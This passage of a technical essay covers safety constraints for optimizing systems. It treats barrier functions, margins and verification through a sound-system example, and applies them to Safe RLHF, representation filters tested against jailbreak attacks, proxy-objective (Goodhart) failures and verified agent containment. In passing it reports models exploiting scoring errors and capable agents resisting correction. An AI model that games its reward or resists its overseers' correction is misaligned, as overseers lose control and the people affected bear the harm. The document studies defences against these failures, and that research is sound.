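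The effect of aliasing depends on where the designers put the filter. If they treat it as part of the environment, the program learns about the filter only from rewards. If they build it into the policy, the learning signal passes back through the filter, which removes the part of the signal that points across the boundary. The experiments confirmed that aliasing does more harm in the second design, but with suitable corrections that design matched or beat the first in a range of tasks.

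The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed action and the one the filter allows, which trains the program to propose actions that need little correction. But the penalty is zero for every permitted action, including one exactly at the filter's limit, so a program that gets more reward closer to the limit still has a reason to act there.

### When the limit is a learned judgement

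A simulator can count how often a robot breaks its speed limit, but the harmfulness of a text can't be measured directly, so developers of language models train a second model to estimate it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the usual approach, Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A reward model learns from people's preferences which answers are helpful, and a cost model learns which are harmful. The developers then train the language model to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost within a budget, weighting the cost by a multiplier that adapts during training.

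Like every average budget, this formulation lets many harmless answers offset a few very harmful ones. It also makes the limit uncertain, because training favors any answer that the cost model rates as harmless, and so is likely to find harmful answers that the model rates wrongly.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a two-step method. The developers first train the model under a tighter, deliberately pessimistic version of the cost budget. They then test separately whether an upper confidence bound on the model's actual cost meets the original budget.

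The pessimistic constraint is necessary because a model whose true average cost is exactly at the limit will usually fail the test. If the test requires 95 per cent confidence and the errors in the measured average are normally distributed, such a model passes only 5 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a model's true average has to be about 3.3 standard errors below the limit. With 1,000 test answers whose costs have a standard deviation of 1, that margin is about 0.1. Without the pessimistic constraint, nothing in the optimization would favor leaving this margin.

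The method's designers tested it on three small models with 1.5 to 3.2 billion parameters. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. "Safe" here means that the cost model's estimate of average cost is within the budget.

Other researchers have changed what the constraint measures. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires the new model's answers to exceed any given cost level no more often than a reference model's do. This controls the worst answers as well as the average, but a less safe reference model makes the constraint looser. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a separate constraint for each training example and penalizes any relaxation of it, so that a good result on one example cannot hide a bad result on another.

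*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits the probability of an unsafe answer and enforces that limit with a barrier condition on training itself. Let g be a measure of violation that is negative inside the safe set of network parameters. As training changes the parameters, g must satisfy

dg/dt ≤ −κ·g.

With h = −g, this is the condition for a control barrier function with decay rate κ. The method corrects each training step only as much as the condition requires, so training can still eventually use up the slack.

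### Filters inside a language model

A filter can also act while a language model is writing. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers that represents the text so far. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn a safe set of these representations from examples that people or automated tests have labelled safe or unsafe. The set is a polytope, a region with flat sides, and each side is one linear constraint. If a representation falls outside the polytope, the filter searches for the smallest change that moves it back in, and the model continues from the changed representation.

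They tested the filter against nine attacks, which try to make a model give harmful answers. For each model, they trained the polytope on examples from the three most effective attacks and tested it on all nine. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to check whether the filter damaged ordinary abilities.

| Model | Successful attacks without the filter | Successful attacks with the filter |
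|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Accuracy on the exam changed by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also used the same polytope as a pass-fail rule that refuses any request outside it. On Ministral-8B, this rule cut the exam score from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent, presumably because it refused many harmless questions. When the learned limit is wrong, a small correction does much less damage than refusing the request.

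The limit is wrong fairly often. The polytope classified 91 per cent of test examples correctly for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B and 84 per cent for Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary neural network classifier was more accurate on all three models, but Chen and colleagues found that accuracy alone did not determine how well a classifier worked as a defence.

The smallest change that satisfies the constraints puts the representation exactly on the polytope's surface, though in practice the filter takes only a few approximate steps towards that point. A learned classifier is least certain at the surface, so the filter tends to leave corrected text where the safety judgement is least reliable. The training method pushes labelled examples away from the surface by a set margin, but the filter doesn't require the corrected representation to keep a margin.

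*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses safety classifiers of this sort as control barrier functions as the language model generates text. The method can merge several constraints into one filter without retraining the model. The paper reports far fewer successful attacks and unsafe answers across several model families. The method's theoretical guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended meaning of safety.

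Singh and colleagues simulated a filter that keeps a margin below its toxicity threshold, and they calculate how much of that margin can cover errors in the classifier. Their method needs a smooth classifier, so they would replace one that isn't smooth with a close copy. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than η and the filter keeps a margin of ε for the copy, the original still has a margin of at least ε − η. For instance, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.03, at least 0.07 remains.

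This only covers disagreement between two classifiers. If the original classifier gives a harmful text a low score, the filter will let it through even with the full margin. Singh and colleagues also say that their guarantees apply to an idealized transformer, not to a language model in use. The idealized transformer changes continuously from layer to layer and doesn't choose its words at random.

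## What can be proved under each method?

Every safety theorem has conditions, as the guarantee for the idealized transformer does, and these conditions differ by method. The table gives the basic result for each method in the sound system.

| Method | What the theorem says | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hard check on each plan | Every accepted plan stays at or below 80 dB in the model | The checker is correct, and the system carries out the plan it checked |
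| Fixed penalty | The best plan stays at or below 80 dB | The weight exceeds the reward per decibel of any violation |
| Logarithmic barrier | The best plan has a slack of μ/λ | A best plan exists |
| Control barrier function | A system that starts within the limit never exceeds it | Every safe state has a permitted action, and the controller always takes one |
| Tightened constraint | The true level stays at or below 80 dB | No error is larger than the margin |

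All five results assume that 80 dB is the right limit. The results for penalties and barriers describe the best plan, so they protect the listeners only if the optimizer finds it. The other three apply to any plan the optimizer proposes.

### Does the proof depend on the optimizer?

Suppose a program calculates the loudest level that a playlist will reach and accepts the playlist only if that level is at most 80 dB. If the calculation is correct, every accepted playlist stays within the limit in the model. This holds whether the playlist came from a careful engineer, a random number generator or an optimizer heavily rewarded for loudness. People still have to trust the model and the checking program, and make sure that nobody edits the playlist after the check. There is no guarantee that any playlist will pass, so the system also needs a safe fallback for when none does.

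An optimizer that uses a fixed penalty may still be above the limit if it stops early. With a logarithmic barrier, the optimizer is safe even if it never finds the best plan, as long as it starts below the limit and never crosses it, so the proof has to show that every step stays below the limit.

Some theorems cover each training step but give weaker guarantees. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) train a policy with a risk score that grows with the size of a violation. They prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, an update can raise the reward and lower the risk even when the two goals conflict. They also bound the number of updates needed to bring the risk close to its minimum. Neither result guarantees that the policy is safe in every state.

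### Safe steps with a logarithmic barrier

Usmanova and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that learn by trying things out, such as a sound system that tests levels on real loudspeakers. With high probability, every level the system tries is within the limit, from the first to the last. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The system starts at a known safe point with positive slack under every limit.
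- The designers know a bound M on how sharply the slack can curve as the system moves.
- Measurement errors average out to zero, and the designers know how widely they spread.
- No step is longer than a cap that depends on the slack.

Let s be the slack and θ the rate at which it changes in the chosen direction. The cap on the length of a step is

s/(2|θ| + √(s·M)).

A step of length r uses at most |θ|·r + ½·M·r² of the slack s. The cap on r limits this to s/2, half the slack. In the sound system, the slack falls by 1 dB for each decibel the volume rises, so θ is 1, M is zero and the cap is s/2. From 50 dB, one step can raise the volume to at most 65 dB, whereas the full Newton step described earlier raised it to 110 dB.

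Because the system only has noisy measurements, it estimates the slack cautiously as the measured value minus σ·√ln(1/δ), where σ describes the spread of the error and δ is the accepted chance that a given estimate is wrong. With one limit and 1,000 steps, the proof relies on 3,000 estimates. If δ is one in a million, the chance of any violation is at most 0.3 per cent. With σ = 0.2 dB, the system subtracts about 0.74 dB from each reading, so a measured slack of 4 dB allows a step of 1.6 dB. A microphone that always reads 1 dB low breaks the condition on errors, and averaging more readings doesn't correct this error.

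Usmanova and colleagues point out that this safety proof holds for any search procedure whose steps stay within the cap, with or without the barrier. The barrier is there to keep the search moving. If the system only maximized loudness, it would halve its slack at every step, and its steps would shrink towards zero as the measured slack approached 0.74 dB. With several loudspeakers, it could get stuck against one limit before it had adjusted the others.

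With the barrier, the slack stays above a floor of

½·(l/(4L·(2m + 1)))ᵐ·μ,

where m is the number of limits and L bounds how fast the reward and the slacks can change. The number l comes from an extra condition, that near the boundary there is always a direction in which all the small slacks grow at a rate of at least l. For the sound system, l and L are both about 1, so with μ = 10 the floor is about 0.4 dB. The optimum has a slack of 10 dB when c is 1, so the floor is very cautious. With five limits it drops to about 0.00000003 dB, which is enough for the convergence proof but useless as a safety margin.

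Safe learning also takes many measurements. In convex problems, the number grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the acceptable loss of reward, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many. Usmanova and colleagues estimate that staying safe under limits the system doesn't know in advance multiplies the number of measurements by about 1/ε³ when the system can measure only values and not gradients. In nonconvex problems, the method may converge to a plan that isn't the best, but the safety result still holds.

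### Extending the proof to policies and human judgements

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) applies the same method to reinforcement learning. It proves that, with high probability, every policy the program tries during training meets its limits on expected cost. Many earlier guarantees covered only the average over all the policies tried, so a program could satisfy them by alternating between policies 10 units over budget and 10 units under. The stronger guarantee needs about 1/ε⁶ samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the best comparable method with an average guarantee. Ignoring constants, that is a hundred times as many samples at ε = 0.1.

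Both methods need numerical measurements of safety. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace them with yes-or-no answers from people. Each round has three stages:

1. The current model writes responses, and evaluators judge whether each one is harmless enough. The method converts the share of positive answers into an estimate of the slack.
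2. The method makes small random changes to the model's parameters, and evaluators compare the changed model's responses with the originals. These comparisons show which changes make the model more helpful or more harmful.
3. The method subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated slack and takes a barrier step that can use up no more than half of what remains.

Under the theorem, every model that the evaluators see, including the randomly changed ones, meets the harmlessness limits with high probability. The conditions include a safe starting model and a known link function, the formula that connects evaluators' answers to the true level of harm. With a common choice of link function, 73 per cent positive answers correspond to a slack of 1 and 52 per cent to a slack of 0.08. If people's answers don't follow the formula, the estimated slack is wrong and the proof no longer applies.

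Chen, Huang and colleagues compared the barrier method with one that adjusts a multiplier and only guarantees that the limits are met on average. In a small artificial problem with three limits, about two thirds of the policies tried with the multiplier method exceeded a limit, while the barrier method had no violations in ten runs. They then trained eight of a language model's 3 billion parameters.

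| Method | Share of models over the limit | Lowest slack | Final helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 0% | 0.025 | 2.74 |
| Multiplier | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |

The starting score was 2.39, so the barrier method achieved about two thirds of the other method's improvement. However, the evaluators were simulated and followed the link function that the method assumes. At the experiment's settings, 300 rounds with one limit take about 157 million judgements. The theoretical number of judgements also includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, which makes the method impractical for training a whole language model. Like any limit on an average, the harmlessness limit still allows some harmful responses.

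### Does a permitted action always exist?

A control barrier function guarantees safety only if the controller can satisfy its condition in every safe state. The limits of real actuators often make this impossible. Suppose a motor turns the volume knob and can slow the rise by at most 1 dB per second each second. If the volume is rising at v dB per second, it will rise by at least another v²/2 dB before it stops. At 76 dB and 4 dB per second, it will reach 84 dB whatever the controller does.

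Designers can allow for this with a different function. While the volume is rising, they can use

h = 80 − x − v²/2,

which is the slack that would remain after full braking. Under full braking h stays constant, so braking always satisfies the condition as long as h is zero or more. The guarantee now covers fewer states than all those below 80 dB, but it holds in every one of them. Input limits also make verification harder. In *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025), they added variables to the proof and increased the time the solver needed.

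The theorem's requirement that the gradient of h be nonzero at the boundary matters too. In *Characterizing Safety*, Konda, Ames and Coogan give a counterexample that corresponds to setting h = (80 − x)³ while the volume rises steadily by 1 dB per second. This h is positive below the 80 dB limit and negative above it, as required, but its rate of change, −3·(80 − x)², is zero at the limit. A test at the boundary alone would therefore pass, even though the volume goes on to exceed the limit. Checking dh/dt ≥ −α·h throughout the safe set would reveal the problem, because the condition fails below the limit once the slack, 80 − x, is less than 3/α. Konda and colleagues show that suitable conditions on the whole region can prove invariance without any assumption about the gradient.

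### When does a control barrier function exist?

If a proposed function fails, designers need to know whether to try another one or conclude that no controller can keep the system safe. Converse theorems give conditions under which a set that some controller can keep safe must have a control barrier function. If such a set is closed and bounded, any smooth h that describes it and has a nonzero gradient on its boundary will work with some increasing function α of h. If h fails with every α, then no controller can keep the set safe, but failure with a single α doesn't establish this.

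For unbounded sets, the choice of h matters more. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, give an example with two state variables:

dx/dt = x·y + 1, dy/dt = −y + u.

The safe set is all states where x is zero or more. It is forward invariant under any control, because x rises at a rate of 1 whenever it reaches zero. But the obvious choice, h = x, is not a control barrier function. At x = 1 and y = −1,000, h falls at a rate of 999, and it falls faster as y decreases, so no limit on the rate of fall that depends only on h can hold. The function h = x·eʸ describes the same safe set and is a control barrier function. With u = 0, its rate of change is eʸ, which is always positive.

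Mestres and Cortés prove that a control barrier function exists for several kinds of unbounded sets, including those described by a polynomial if the system and its safe controller are also polynomial. They also show that such a function doesn't guarantee a usable controller. In one of their examples, every state has a permitted action, but the permitted actions form two separate groups, around −1 for low values of x and around 1 for high values. A controller has to jump between the groups, and the invariance theorem doesn't cover controllers that jump. This can't happen in the sound system, where every rate of change up to a limit is permitted.

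### Checking a neural network

For complicated machines, researchers often train a neural network to serve as h. Training makes the network more likely to satisfy the condition but doesn't guarantee it, so someone has to check the result. Testing a million random states could miss a small region where the condition fails.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) expresses the check as one logical formula. The formula requires h to be negative at every state outside the designers' safe set. Each state inside the set must either have a negative h, which means the guarantee doesn't cover it, or have an available action for which dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

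The program divides the states into small regions. For each region, it calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output and gradient, then combines them with similar bounds on the machine's motion to bound the condition. If the lower bound on the condition is zero or more throughout the region, the condition holds there. If the upper bound is negative at some state with h ≥ 0, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and tries again.

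On two benchmark problems, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver, took 635 and 1,820 seconds for the same networks. On two others, the new method finished in 25 and 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The hardest problem took 36 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer and required more than three million regions.

The number of regions can grow quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and 10¹⁶ for eight. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) puts the practical limit for a similar check on a uniform grid at about six to eight variables. Methods that alternate between training a network and searching for counterexamples typically handle no more than 12 variables. A language model's internal representation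 consists of thousands of numbers, far more than this kind of check can handle.

### What the margin in a tightened constraint proves

A tightened constraint keeps the true level at or below 80 if the error is at most m. The planned level is at most 80 − m, so the true level is at most (80 − m) + m = 80. The designers have to justify the bound on the error. If that bound is statistical, the conclusion holds only with the corresponding probability.

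A predictive controller also needs a proof that it will always have a permitted plan. Designers usually require each plan to end in a state from which a simple backup rule can keep the system safe indefinitely. At the next step, the controller can then reuse the rest of its old plan and add one action from the backup rule. In a suitably designed tube controller, this new plan also meets the tightened limits after any disturbance within the assumed bound, so if the first plan is permitted, a permitted plan will exist at every later step.

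When an error exceeds its bound, the theorem no longer applies, but the violation may be small. In the earlier constant-width tube example, a drift of up to 0.5 dB per step required a margin of 2.7 dB. If the drift reaches 0.6 dB per step, the level can be up to 3.2 dB above the nominal path, so the music exceeds the limit by at most about 0.5 dB.

### Why slack makes a proof easier

No algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves functions such as sine. Numerical solvers also make rounding errors, so they can't reliably distinguish a slack of zero from a tiny violation. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) addresses both problems by allowing a tolerance δ. For statements whose variables have bounded ranges, its algorithm reports either that the statement is true or that a slightly stronger version is false. The stronger version replaces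 a condition such as "slack > 0" with "slack > δ".

Suppose a solver has to show that the slack is positive in every state that a plan could reach, with δ = 0.1 dB.

| Smallest slack in any state | Is it above 0? | Is it above 0.1 dB? | Answers the solver may give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 dB | Yes | Yes | "The claim is true" |
| 0.05 dB | Yes | No | Either |
| −0.2 dB | No | No | "The stronger claim is false" |

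The solver never approves an unsafe plan, but it may fail to approve a safe plan with less than 0.1 dB of slack. A plan at exactly 80 dB is safe but has zero slack, so no positive tolerance δ, however small, guarantees its approval. An optimizer under a plain hard constraint tends to choose plans at exactly this limit. A margin of 0.5 dB leaves enough slack to guarantee approval, but it reduces the reward by about 0.5·λ points.

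Solvers such as dReal usually search for a violation instead of proving safety directly. *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013) defines a tolerance for this search, which loosens each condition by δ. The solver reports either that no violation exists or that one exists under the loosened conditions. The second answer may be a false alarm, caused by a state that comes close to the limit without crossing it.

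Slack also saves computing time. Vertovec and colleagues found that their program had to split regions most finely where h or the barrier condition was close to zero, and that rough bounds were enough elsewhere.

Designers can also train a controller to a stricter standard than they intend to prove. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the decay rate in the proof can differ from the one in the design. Suppose the designers train with γ = 0.1, which requires a system with 4 dB of slack to keep at least 3.6 dB after one step. If they verify with γ = 0.5, the system has to keep only 2 dB, so it can miss the training target by up to 1.6 dB at that point and still meet the condition being proved. This doesn't help at the boundary, where both conditions require the next slack to be zero or more. To gain a margin there, the designers have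 to train with a tighter limit.

### Measuring how close a run comes to breaking a rule

Many safety rules involve time. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators that mean "always", "eventually" or "within five seconds". It ordinarily classifies a run of the system as either satisfying a rule or breaking it. Quantitative semantics instead give the run a score, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it.

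The score for "the level is below 80 dB" is the slack, 80 − x, where x is the level in dB. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

Suppose the sound must always stay below 80 dB and must drop below 50 dB within five seconds of a fire alarm. One evening the music peaks at 77.5 dB, so the first rule scores 2.5. In the five seconds after an alarm, the level falls as low as 49 dB, so the second rule scores 1. The whole specification scores 1, the lower of the two. If the loudness at every moment were off by less than 1 dB, both rules would still be met.

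A verifier can require a minimum score, which works as a tightened constraint for the whole specification, and a learning program can use the score as a graded training signal. But silence would score highest, so designers may want to cap the score. Another drawback is that the score reflects only the rule closest to failure. If one rule is in decibels and another in metres, the units determine which counts as closest, much as a logarithmic barrier's margin depends on how designers write the limit.

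### A barrier for the search and a hard check for acceptance

Designers can combine a barrier's graded signal with a hard check's guarantee by separating search from verification. A search program proposes a plan, using a reward with a logarithmic barrier or any other penalty. A verifier then tries to prove that the plan meets the limit. The system carries out the plan if the verifier finds a proof, and otherwise takes a default action that the designers have already proved safe, such as muting the sound.

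The system then acts only on plans proved safe in the model. The proof doesn't use the barrier parameter or the reward, so an error in either can't make the system unsafe as long as the verifier is sound. Suppose a programmer uses the faulty barrier with the squared slack, which rewards loudness above the limit. The search may propose 120 dB every evening, but the verifier will reject it each time. The system will therefore play nothing, and the designers will soon learn that something is wrong.

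The barrier still affects how often the system can do something useful. Suppose the search program relies on a quick estimate of loudness that differs from the verifier's calculation by a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5 dB. Without a barrier the search aims for exactly 80 dB, and the verifier rejects half of its proposals. With μ = 1 and c = 1 it aims for 79 dB, and the verifier rejects about 2 per cent. If c rises to 4, the margin shrinks to 0.25 dB and the rejection rate rises to 31 per cent. A barrier alone would turn the stronger incentive into a greater risk to the listeners, but here it leads to more evenings without music. (If the verifier uses a statistical test instead of a proof, it also has to allow for the number of proposals, since some unsafe ones will pass by luck.)

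Usmanova and colleagues' learning method has the same structure on a small scale. The cap on each step makes the search safe in any direction, and the barrier keeps enough slack for the search to make progress.

Kushwaha and Biron recommend a similar division for reinforcement learning, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter when the controller acts. They note that shaping the reward doesn't by itself guarantee invariance. In the studies they reviewed, controllers with hard filters typically had violation rates at or near zero in use, while those trained only with shaped rewards broke their limits in 1 to 10 per cent of cases. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is rough. The filter's guarantee depends on an accurate model and on a permitted action always being available. Muting the output isn't a workable default for an aircraft, so it needs something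 like the fighter jet's backup turn.

In the guaranteed safe AI framework, the verifier could certify such a system in two ways. It could check each new controller against the specification, as in the gatekeeper workflow, or it could certify the filter and the default action once for any controller used with them, so that retraining the controller would not require a new proof. The second option suits a large neural network that nobody can verify directly, provided the filter is simple enough to verify.

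A barrier can also help when the specification limits a probability. If the threshold is 10⁻⁴, the designers can define the slack as how many factors of ten the proven bound is below the threshold, so a bound of 10⁻⁶ has a slack of 2. The search then favors controllers with lower proven bounds, while the verifier still accepts or rejects them by the original threshold.

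## Which dangers does a margin leave in place, and which does it create?

A verifier can reject every plan above 80 dB and still accept one that damages the listeners' hearing, because the specification limits only loudness and the risk also depends on how long people listen. *Understanding Noise Exposure Limits* (2016), from the US research institute NIOSH, gives a recommended workplace limit of 85 dB over an eight-hour day (in A-weighted decibels, which follow the sensitivity of the ear). The permitted time halves with each 3 dB increase, to four hours at 88 dB and two at 91, and doubles with each 3 dB decrease.

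### Quieter music for twice as long

At this exchange rate, playing twice as long undoes a 3 dB margin. The workplace rule doesn't settle the case of 77 dB directly, because NIOSH recommends setting the meters that add up a worker's exposure to a threshold of 80 dB. A standard for personal music players fits better. WHO's *Safe listening devices and systems* describes a weekly sound allowance for adults, equal to 40 hours at 80 dB. With the same 3 dB exchange, 80 hours at 77 dB use up exactly that allowance. (The legal US workplace limit, as AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time* sets it out, exchanges 5 dB for a halving of the time. At that rate, 52 per cent more playing time is enough to undo the margin.)

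If the sound system earns c points per decibel for every hour it plays, it will play all 168 hours of the week. At 80 dB, a listener who never leaves receives 4.2 times the weekly allowance. With a 3 dB margin, the listener still receives 2.1 times the allowance, so the margin halves the exposure but doesn't make it safe.

The designers could limit exposure, which combines level and duration. The WHO standard requires software that tracks both, and it lets users choose to have the volume reduced automatically after too much loud listening. But an optimizer under an exposure limit would still play all week, at 73.8 dB, because the extra hours would add far more reward than the lower volume would remove. It would collect almost four times the reward of 40 hours at 80 dB, and the noise would keep people in the building awake. NIOSH cites a 1974 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency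 that recommended an average of no more than 70 dB over 24 hours, partly because such an exposure includes no rest. The same report gave 45 dB as the indoor level for avoiding annoyance and interference with speech. The exposure limit accounts for duration, but it still omits the need for rest and the disturbance to people nearby.

### Features missing from the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such omissions. In its model, people care about L features of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Limited resources prevent all the features from growing at once. A robot maximizes a proxy objective that rises with some of the features but omits at least one.

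If the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted feature further, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and score higher.

That alone doesn't show that people end up worse off, since the gains might be worth the loss. The main theorem gives the condition under which they are not. For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The robot will then push utility below any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement to the same work, gives three properties that together are sufficient:

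- Each feature contributes separately to utility and to the use of resources.
- Each extra unit of a feature uses at least some fixed amount of resources.
- The utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first and later drops below its starting value, so an early test would have looked encouraging.

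The theorem assumes that the proxy always rises with the features it contains, and a cap on loudness breaks that assumption. If only loudness earns reward, a system at its cap gains nothing by sacrificing anything else. But the incentive to sacrifice other things returns if even one rewarded feature has no cap, as was the case with hours of playing time.

One remedy in the paper is to hold every omitted feature at its initial value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to apply because designers would have to protect features they couldn't list. Another remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot might destroy much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain before anyone intervened, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. Replacing the proxy works better if the robot never sacrifices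 omitted features needlessly. People can then build each proxy from the features they currently value most per unit of resources, and small improvements in that proxy are real improvements.

### A proof about an empty log

A specification can also name the right feature but fail to measure it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified the software through which an AI agent reads files and calls tools. Their proof doesn't depend on the AI's intentions because it treats the AI as a source of arbitrary commands. It shows, for example, that the software lets the agent read only files inside its workspace and call only tools on an approved list.

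Language models wrote the specifications and proofs from a fixed template. For one of the two test programs, the template had no fields for the program's own sensitive actions. When the model was given the program's code, it left the corresponding template field blank. The safety condition covered every entry in that field, so with no entries it was true whatever the program did.

The specification passed all three automatic checks, which confirmed that the code was well formed, that the proof failed without its central assumption, and that the proof also failed after another model inserted a plausible error. None tested whether each safety condition applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that, for each monitored field, the program can reach a state where that field is non-empty.

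The sound system would have the same fault if its specification required every level in a log to be at most 80 dB and the program never wrote to the log. The empty log would still pass if the limit were tightened to 77 dB, or even to 10 dB. The smallest slack in an empty log is infinite by the usual convention, so a verifier that required a large margin would approve this system more readily than a working one.

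### When distance from the wrong limit still helps

A margin in decibels covers an error in the decibel limit, and it can also cover an omitted feature if that feature has a known exchange rate with decibels and a known maximum. Suppose that the true requirement for a playing time of T hours per week is

x + 3·log₂(T/40) ≤ 80.

A system that keeps a margin of m decibels meets this requirement for any T up to 40·2^(m/3) hours. A margin of 3 dB covers 80 hours. A margin of 6.2 dB covers all 168 hours of the week, so the designers could protect the listeners' weekly allowance without measuring time.

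The same margin does little to help the neighbours sleep, which might require another 30 dB, and nothing for listeners who object to the lyrics. Similarly, Moon and Varshney's guarantee covers what an agent does to files and tools but not whether it tells the truth. Designers who rely on a margin therefore need a reason to think the harms they left out shrink as the measured quantity moves away from its limit.

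### Limiting the optimization itself

If designers can't list every feature, they might weaken the search instead. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for this approach for general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are finite. The objective is also an imperfect translation of what the developers want. So there is always a gap between the score and the real goal.

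The effect of strong optimization depends largely on whether extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the score. If they are, a very high score usually reflects a good result, and further optimization helps. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and further optimization can make the real outcome worse. Nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal. Maier and colleagues expect the harmful case for general-purpose systems, whose errors can grow in many directions, and fear that capable agents would also resist correction. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

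Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for an agent that pursues a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. A poorly specified objective does no harm in an untrained robot that just falls over, but an extremely capable robot with such an objective might rearrange the world. Under their conditions, designers would need to supply an impractical amount of information to avoid catastrophe by improving the objective. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

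Unlike a margin on loudness, these proposals reduce the pressure on every omitted feature at once, because they weaken the search itself. But the right amount of search is as hard to find as the right margin. Developers who stop early can't know whether they stopped early enough, and if extreme errors are rare, a limit only reduces performance. The mathematical results that Maier and colleagues rely on cover particular families of distributions, and the claim that the harmful case is the more likely one for general-purpose AI is a judgement.

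A limited search can also exploit a scoring error that lies close to ordinary behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small model with a handful of possible outputs and an average true reward of about 0.31 before optimization. One faulty score overrates rare, bad outputs. As selection by this score gets stronger, the true reward rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, while a method that limits how far behavior can shift ends at 0.60. The other faulty score overrates an output that is already common, and with it the same limited method reaches a true reward of only 0.04, although its score is 0.87.

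### Aiming for a target

Another way to remove the pressure is to give the system a target instead of something to maximize. SatisfIA, a research project on such "aspiration-based" designs, studies agents that try to make the expected value of some total equal a given number. If the agent's model of the world is correct and the number lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve, some policy meets the target exactly.

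A policy could meet a target for an average by choosing between extremes, even if they are harmful. Suppose the sound system must average 60 dB and can play anything from 0 to 120. A coin toss each evening could decide whether it plays silence or 120 dB. The project's example is an agent that must restore the Earth's average temperature and chooses at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

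SatisfIA's algorithm is designed to use intermediate actions. At every step it calculates the range of totals still achievable after each action. It picks one action that would undershoot the target and one that would overshoot it, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average meet the target. It then passes an adjusted target to the next step. For the sound system, the two actions could be 59 and 61 dB. Many policies meet the same target, so designers can choose among them by general safety criteria, such as preferring those that change the environment least.

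With a target of 2,400 decibel-hours a week, the sound system gains nothing by playing all night, because the extra hours would overshoot the target. A margin on loudness doesn't remove the incentive to play all night. The system still needs a limit on loudness, though, because 20 hours at 120 dB would also meet the target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to several quantities, which would allow separate targets for loudness and duration. Designers would still have to think of each quantity to include.

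The guarantee covers only the expected total, and an error in the world model invalidates it. The safety criteria are also proxies, so an agent that maximized them would bring back the original problem. The approach also requires a fixed decision procedure separate from the learned world model. SatisfIA's working hypotheses rule out a single large neural network that both models the world and makes decisions, so the method doesn't directly apply to such systems.

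### A cautious car with no permitted action

Margins and barriers can leave a controller with no permitted action even when the specification is complete. In *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues simulated a car with a target speed of 30 metres per second approaching another car that starts 100 metres ahead and travels at 16. The barrier function h is the gap minus 1.8 times the approaching car's speed, the decay rate α is 0.5 per second, and the brakes can slow the car by at most a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The controller always found a permitted action when the car started at 26 or 28 metres per second, but it reached a state where none existed when the car started at 30 or 32.

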